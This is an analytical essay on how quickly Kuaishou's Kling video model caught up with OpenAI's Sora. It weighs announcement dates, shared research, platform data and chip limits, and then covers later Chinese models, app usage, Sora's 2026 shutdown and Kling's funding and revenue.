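Kuaishou unveiled Kling 112 days after OpenAI showed Sora. *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world*, a July 2024 New York Times article by Tobin and Metz, used Kling as its opening example of Chinese companies catching up. Qu Dongqi, a start-up founder who had used Kuaishou's technology to animate an old family photograph, told them that people in China already had "better solutions", while friends in America still could not use Sora. Kai-Fu Lee, who co-founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, was speaking about Chinese AI in general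 when he told them that China had disproved the belief that it lacked the talent or technology to compete. Neither Qu nor Lee estimated the gap in months.

The 112 days are more impressive given the state of Chinese video models that spring. In late April, the Beijing start-up Shengshu presented Vidu, which it said could make 16-second clips. Vidu had managed only four seconds in February, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Startup Unveils AI Video Software to Rival OpenAI’s Sora* (2024). Chen Chen, a partner at the consultancy Analysys, considered Shengshu a leader in Chinese AI but said Sora remained far ahead in the length, variety and richness of its videos. Less than six weeks later, Kuaishou was advertising two-minute clips and taking applications from users.

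This argument is flawed because companies choose when to announce their models. Both models existed before they were announced, Sora in February and Kling in June. Neither company appears to have said when its model first worked as advertised, but suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had Sora working 90 days before announcing it and Kuaishou had Kling working 30 days before. The gap in capability would then be 112 + 90 − 30 = 172 days, or nearly six months. With different delays, it could be shorter than 112 days. The same objection applies to any comparison of announcement dates, but none of the analysts quoted in coverage of the launch seems to have raised it.

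The 112 days between Sora's announcement and Kling's launch also measure a gap in capability only if Kling could do in June what Sora could do in February. Kuaishou was ahead on access, since it opened Kling to the world 138 days before OpenAI released Sora to subscribers. In February 2024, OpenAI advertised one-minute clips made in a single generation. The first users of the Sora product could not make them, and Kling's users still could not in the autumn of 2026, when the limit was 30 seconds.

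It is therefore fair to say that a Chinese company took months to put a serious rival to Sora into some users' hands. It is much less certain that China matched Sora's quality that quickly. A year later, even Kuaishou did not say it had caught up with every American company. Wan Pengfei, who led the technical team behind Kling, told Guan (2025), in *Exclusive Interview with Kuaishou’s Koling*, that there was a gap between Kuaishou and Google, "but it's not that big".

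### Whether Kuaishou followed OpenAI's route

Kuaishou said on its website that Kling used technology similar to Sora's, as TechNode (2024) reported the day after the launch. Yiran Chen, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Duke University, told Tobin and Metz that Chinese companies were "good at replicating and improving what the U.S. already has" but not as good at inventing something completely new. Chen was describing Chinese AI companies generally, but the description fits Kling.

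Even without the details, OpenAI's demos and technical report showed competitors that a diffusion transformer could produce a coherent minute of video and that its results improved with more computing power. Caixin cited estimates that replicating Sora would take thousands of Nvidia's best chips and could cost tens of millions of dollars. A company will more readily spend that much on a design that has already worked.

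Chinese researchers had also been developing this approach. A team at Tsinghua University, including Shengshu's chief scientist Zhu Jun, had combined diffusion with a transformer in a model called U-ViT. The team submitted its paper to a leading computer vision conference two months before the diffusion transformer paper came out, according to *Can Chinese companies keep up with Sora?* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Researchers at Renmin University of China, working with the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Hong Kong and others, had also built a diffusion transformer specifically for video, according to Renmin's *Chinese University Creates Sora-like Video Diffusion Transformer, Paper Accepted by ICLR 2024*.

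Zhu said in March 2024 that Shengshu had focused on images and videos a few seconds long because it had far fewer resources than OpenAI. As a competitor, Zhu had an interest in blaming a lack of money and chips rather than a lack of ideas, but the date of the Tsinghua paper supports the claim that Chinese researchers already had the basic idea. They lacked a large, successful demonstration of it, which OpenAI then provided.

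If a public design and a successful demonstration were enough, other Chinese companies should have done as well as Kuaishou. Kling may well have been better than its Chinese rivals, but clip length alone does not show it. Kuaishou claimed two-minute clips, but Kling's first users got five seconds. ByteDance's Dreamina, unveiled in late March, made clips of three to six seconds, as Caixin noted when Kling came out. Shengshu claimed 16 seconds for Vidu, which was not yet open to the public.

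American companies were announcing and releasing video models at the same time. In May, Google had presented Veo, which it said could make clips of more than a minute, but it was also closed to the public, as nss magazine noted. On 12 June, six days after Kling's launch, Luma AI released Dream Machine, whose five-second clips had slightly more pixels per frame than Kling's. Anyone could sign up for it, while Kling still had a waitlist. By 18 June, Runway had teased a major update to its model, which became Gen-3, and the artist Guizang told Yang that people would have many options by the end of the year. By the time OpenAI released Sora in December, Runway, Luma, Kuaishou and the Chinese start-up MiniMax had all released "impressive rivals", according to VentureBeat (2026).

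That list contains two American and two Chinese companies, so an explanation for Kling's speed that applies only to China is probably wrong or incomplete. A likelier common cause is the published research and OpenAI's demonstration, which were available to everyone. Kling's release after Sora is also weak evidence that Chinese firms only follow, because Luma and Runway released their models after Sora too, and few people would conclude from this that American companies cannot innovate.

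The launch is more informative about chips, because Kuaishou faced American export controls that Luma and Runway did not. Tobin and Metz wrote that worries about obtaining enough chips had not yet prevented Chinese companies from building competitive systems. Kling supports this for one large company and one generation of models. Kuaishou did not disclose how many chips it used or what kind, so it is impossible to tell whether the controls made Kling smaller, later or more expensive. A chip shortage might explain why users got five-second clips and long waits, but so might heavy demand for a free service.

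### Whether owning a video platform helped

Yang's suggestion that the videos uploaded by Kuaishou's users could give Kling an edge over Sora is plausible, because a video model learns how things move from examples and a short-video platform stores an enormous number of them, including everyday scenes of people eating, cooking and dancing. A year later, in *The Realities of AI Video in China*, Guan (2025) made the stronger claim that Chinese companies had used their own stores of video to overtake early foreign leaders such as Runway and Luma. Luma is an odd example, since its video model came out after Kling. Wan, of Kuaishou, also mentioned YouTube among Google's strengths.

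The argument has come mainly from journalists and from Wan, who works for one of the companies concerned. No independent researcher appears to have tested it on Kling.

Kuaishou told Yang that it trained Kling on publicly available internet data. That could include its own users' videos, since anyone can watch most clips on a short-video platform. The statement leaves out how much of the data came from China, whether anyone gave permission, and how Kuaishou filtered the videos and wrote the descriptions needed to train a text-to-video model. If Kuaishou used only data that any other company could collect, its platform gave it no advantage in training data, though it may still have helped in other ways, such as providing engineers experienced in handling video.

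ByteDance is the best test of the theory, and in 2024 it did not fit well. Shan gives 743 million monthly users for Douyin and more than a billion for TikTok, and describes their videos as a huge database for training. But after Sora appeared, ByteDance admitted that its video generators were at a very early stage and well behind the leaders. OpenAI had produced Sora without owning a video platform. Owning a large store of video was therefore neither necessary for a strong model nor enough to produce one quickly.

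Shan expected data to be a handicap for Chinese companies. Censorship had reduced the supply of good Chinese text, and the state tightly regulated film and television, so developers might struggle to find high-quality pictures that reflected life in China accurately. Kling suggests that this was not a serious obstacle. According to Guan, many creators in 2025 said a main reason they chose Kling was its ability to show local people and details. That strength could come from training on Kuaishou's own videos or on Chinese videos gathered from elsewhere on the internet.

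Only Kuaishou can answer the question directly. It could publish the share of Kling's training data that came from its platform, or train two otherwise identical models with and without the platform's videos and compare them.

### Later models

MiniMax, a start-up founded in late 2021, released its first video model, Video-01, in August 2024. It made six-second clips at 720p and 25 frames per second, and people outside China could register with their own phone numbers. The Decoder's *Video-01 AI video generator from MiniMax is the latest Sora challenger* found relatively few errors in the model's images, although their smooth, slightly oversaturated look made them easy to recognise as AI-generated. Zeng and colleagues later rated a MiniMax model among the three best at making video from text.

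MiniMax did not have a video platform like Kuaishou's, so its success is further evidence that a company could build a good video model without one. It also shows that Kling was not the only Chinese success. It is weaker evidence of how good Kling was in June, because MiniMax had almost three more months to work and could learn from Kling as well as Sora. The Decoder still described Sora as the industry benchmark, "at least according to demos and reports".

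By 2026 there was much better evidence that Chinese video models were strong. Artificial Analysis runs the Video Arena, which ranks models by having people choose between pairs of clips without knowing which models made them. Chinese models have repeatedly ranked at or near the top, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*. These blind comparisons give direct evidence of quality and avoid many of the problems that made it hard to compare Kling with the Sora preview.

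Kling no longer led the Chinese field. 杨 reported that ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 in July 2026 and that many creators made it their first choice. ByteDance's success fits the theory that platform data helps, but the company also planned to invest about 200 billion yuan in 2026, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026). Platform owners tend to be rich, so we cannot tell from their success whether data or money mattered more.

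These rankings make it more believable that Kling 1.0 was an early sign of lasting strength rather than a lucky demo. They cannot show that the model equalled Sora, because Chinese companies had two more years to improve. They also do not refute Chen's point about inventing something completely new over five to ten years, since a company can top a ranking with a better version of a familiar design.

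### Users, money and the closing of Sora

Kling's app averaged 7.8 million monthly users worldwide in March 2026, compared with 4.7 million for Sora, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). By then, almost two years after Kling's launch, both companies had replaced their 2024 models. The figures are weak evidence of which 2024 model was better, since price, advertising and availability also affect how many people use an app. In the spring of 2025, ByteDance's Jimeng, the Chinese name for Dreamina, had 8.93 million monthly users to Kling's 1.8 million. Jimeng was faster and cheaper, but Guan described Kling as better at multi-shot sequences and subtle facial expressions.

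OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. It shut the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the last day for developers, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company attributed the decision to a narrower focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). It also said, Engadget reported, that the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world to help robots. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. Interest in the app had also fallen, with new downloads dropping 32% from November to December 2025, a season when most apps do well.

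Fudan University (2026) named competition as a cause of Sora's closing, alongside costs and changed priorities. Kling may have contributed to that competition, but OpenAI did not say so, and VentureBeat cited reports that OpenAI was refocusing to compete with Anthropic for business customers and programmers. The closing therefore does not show that Kling had beaten Sora in quality, in 2024 or later, but it makes OpenAI's earlier explanation for Sora's delay more credible. Kevin Weil said in October 2024 that computing power was one of the things holding Sora back, and it was still a problem when OpenAI gave up the product.

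In July 2026 Kling raised nearly $3 billion from outside investors at an expected valuation of $18 billion, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI raises nearly $3 billion in funding* (2026). The investors included Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and state-backed funds. Jiang (2026), in *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*, called the round the largest ever for a company making AI video models. The valuation exceeded Kuaishou's entire stock market value in late September, roughly $17 billion, even though Kuaishou owned most of Kling. Investors were judging what Kling might earn in future. The funding shows that Kuaishou built a substantial business from its 2024 launch, but it might also have done so with a less capable model and good timing.

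财联社's *可灵AI拟启动港股上市，融资至少10亿美元* (2026) reported that Kling's revenue passed 850 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times that of a year earlier, and that there were plans to list the company in Hong Kong. Brokers expected no growth in the third quarter. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said in November that sales had risen after the full release of Kling 4.0, but that release came in October, after the quarter had ended, so the two statements may both be true.

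Kuaishou as a whole lost 960 million yuan in the third quarter, and its shares fell 11.3% the day after it announced the result, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss*. The company plans to spend 26 billion yuan on capital investment in 2026, mostly on computing power for Kling and its other large models, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Kling brought in just over 1.5 billion yuan in the first half of the year.
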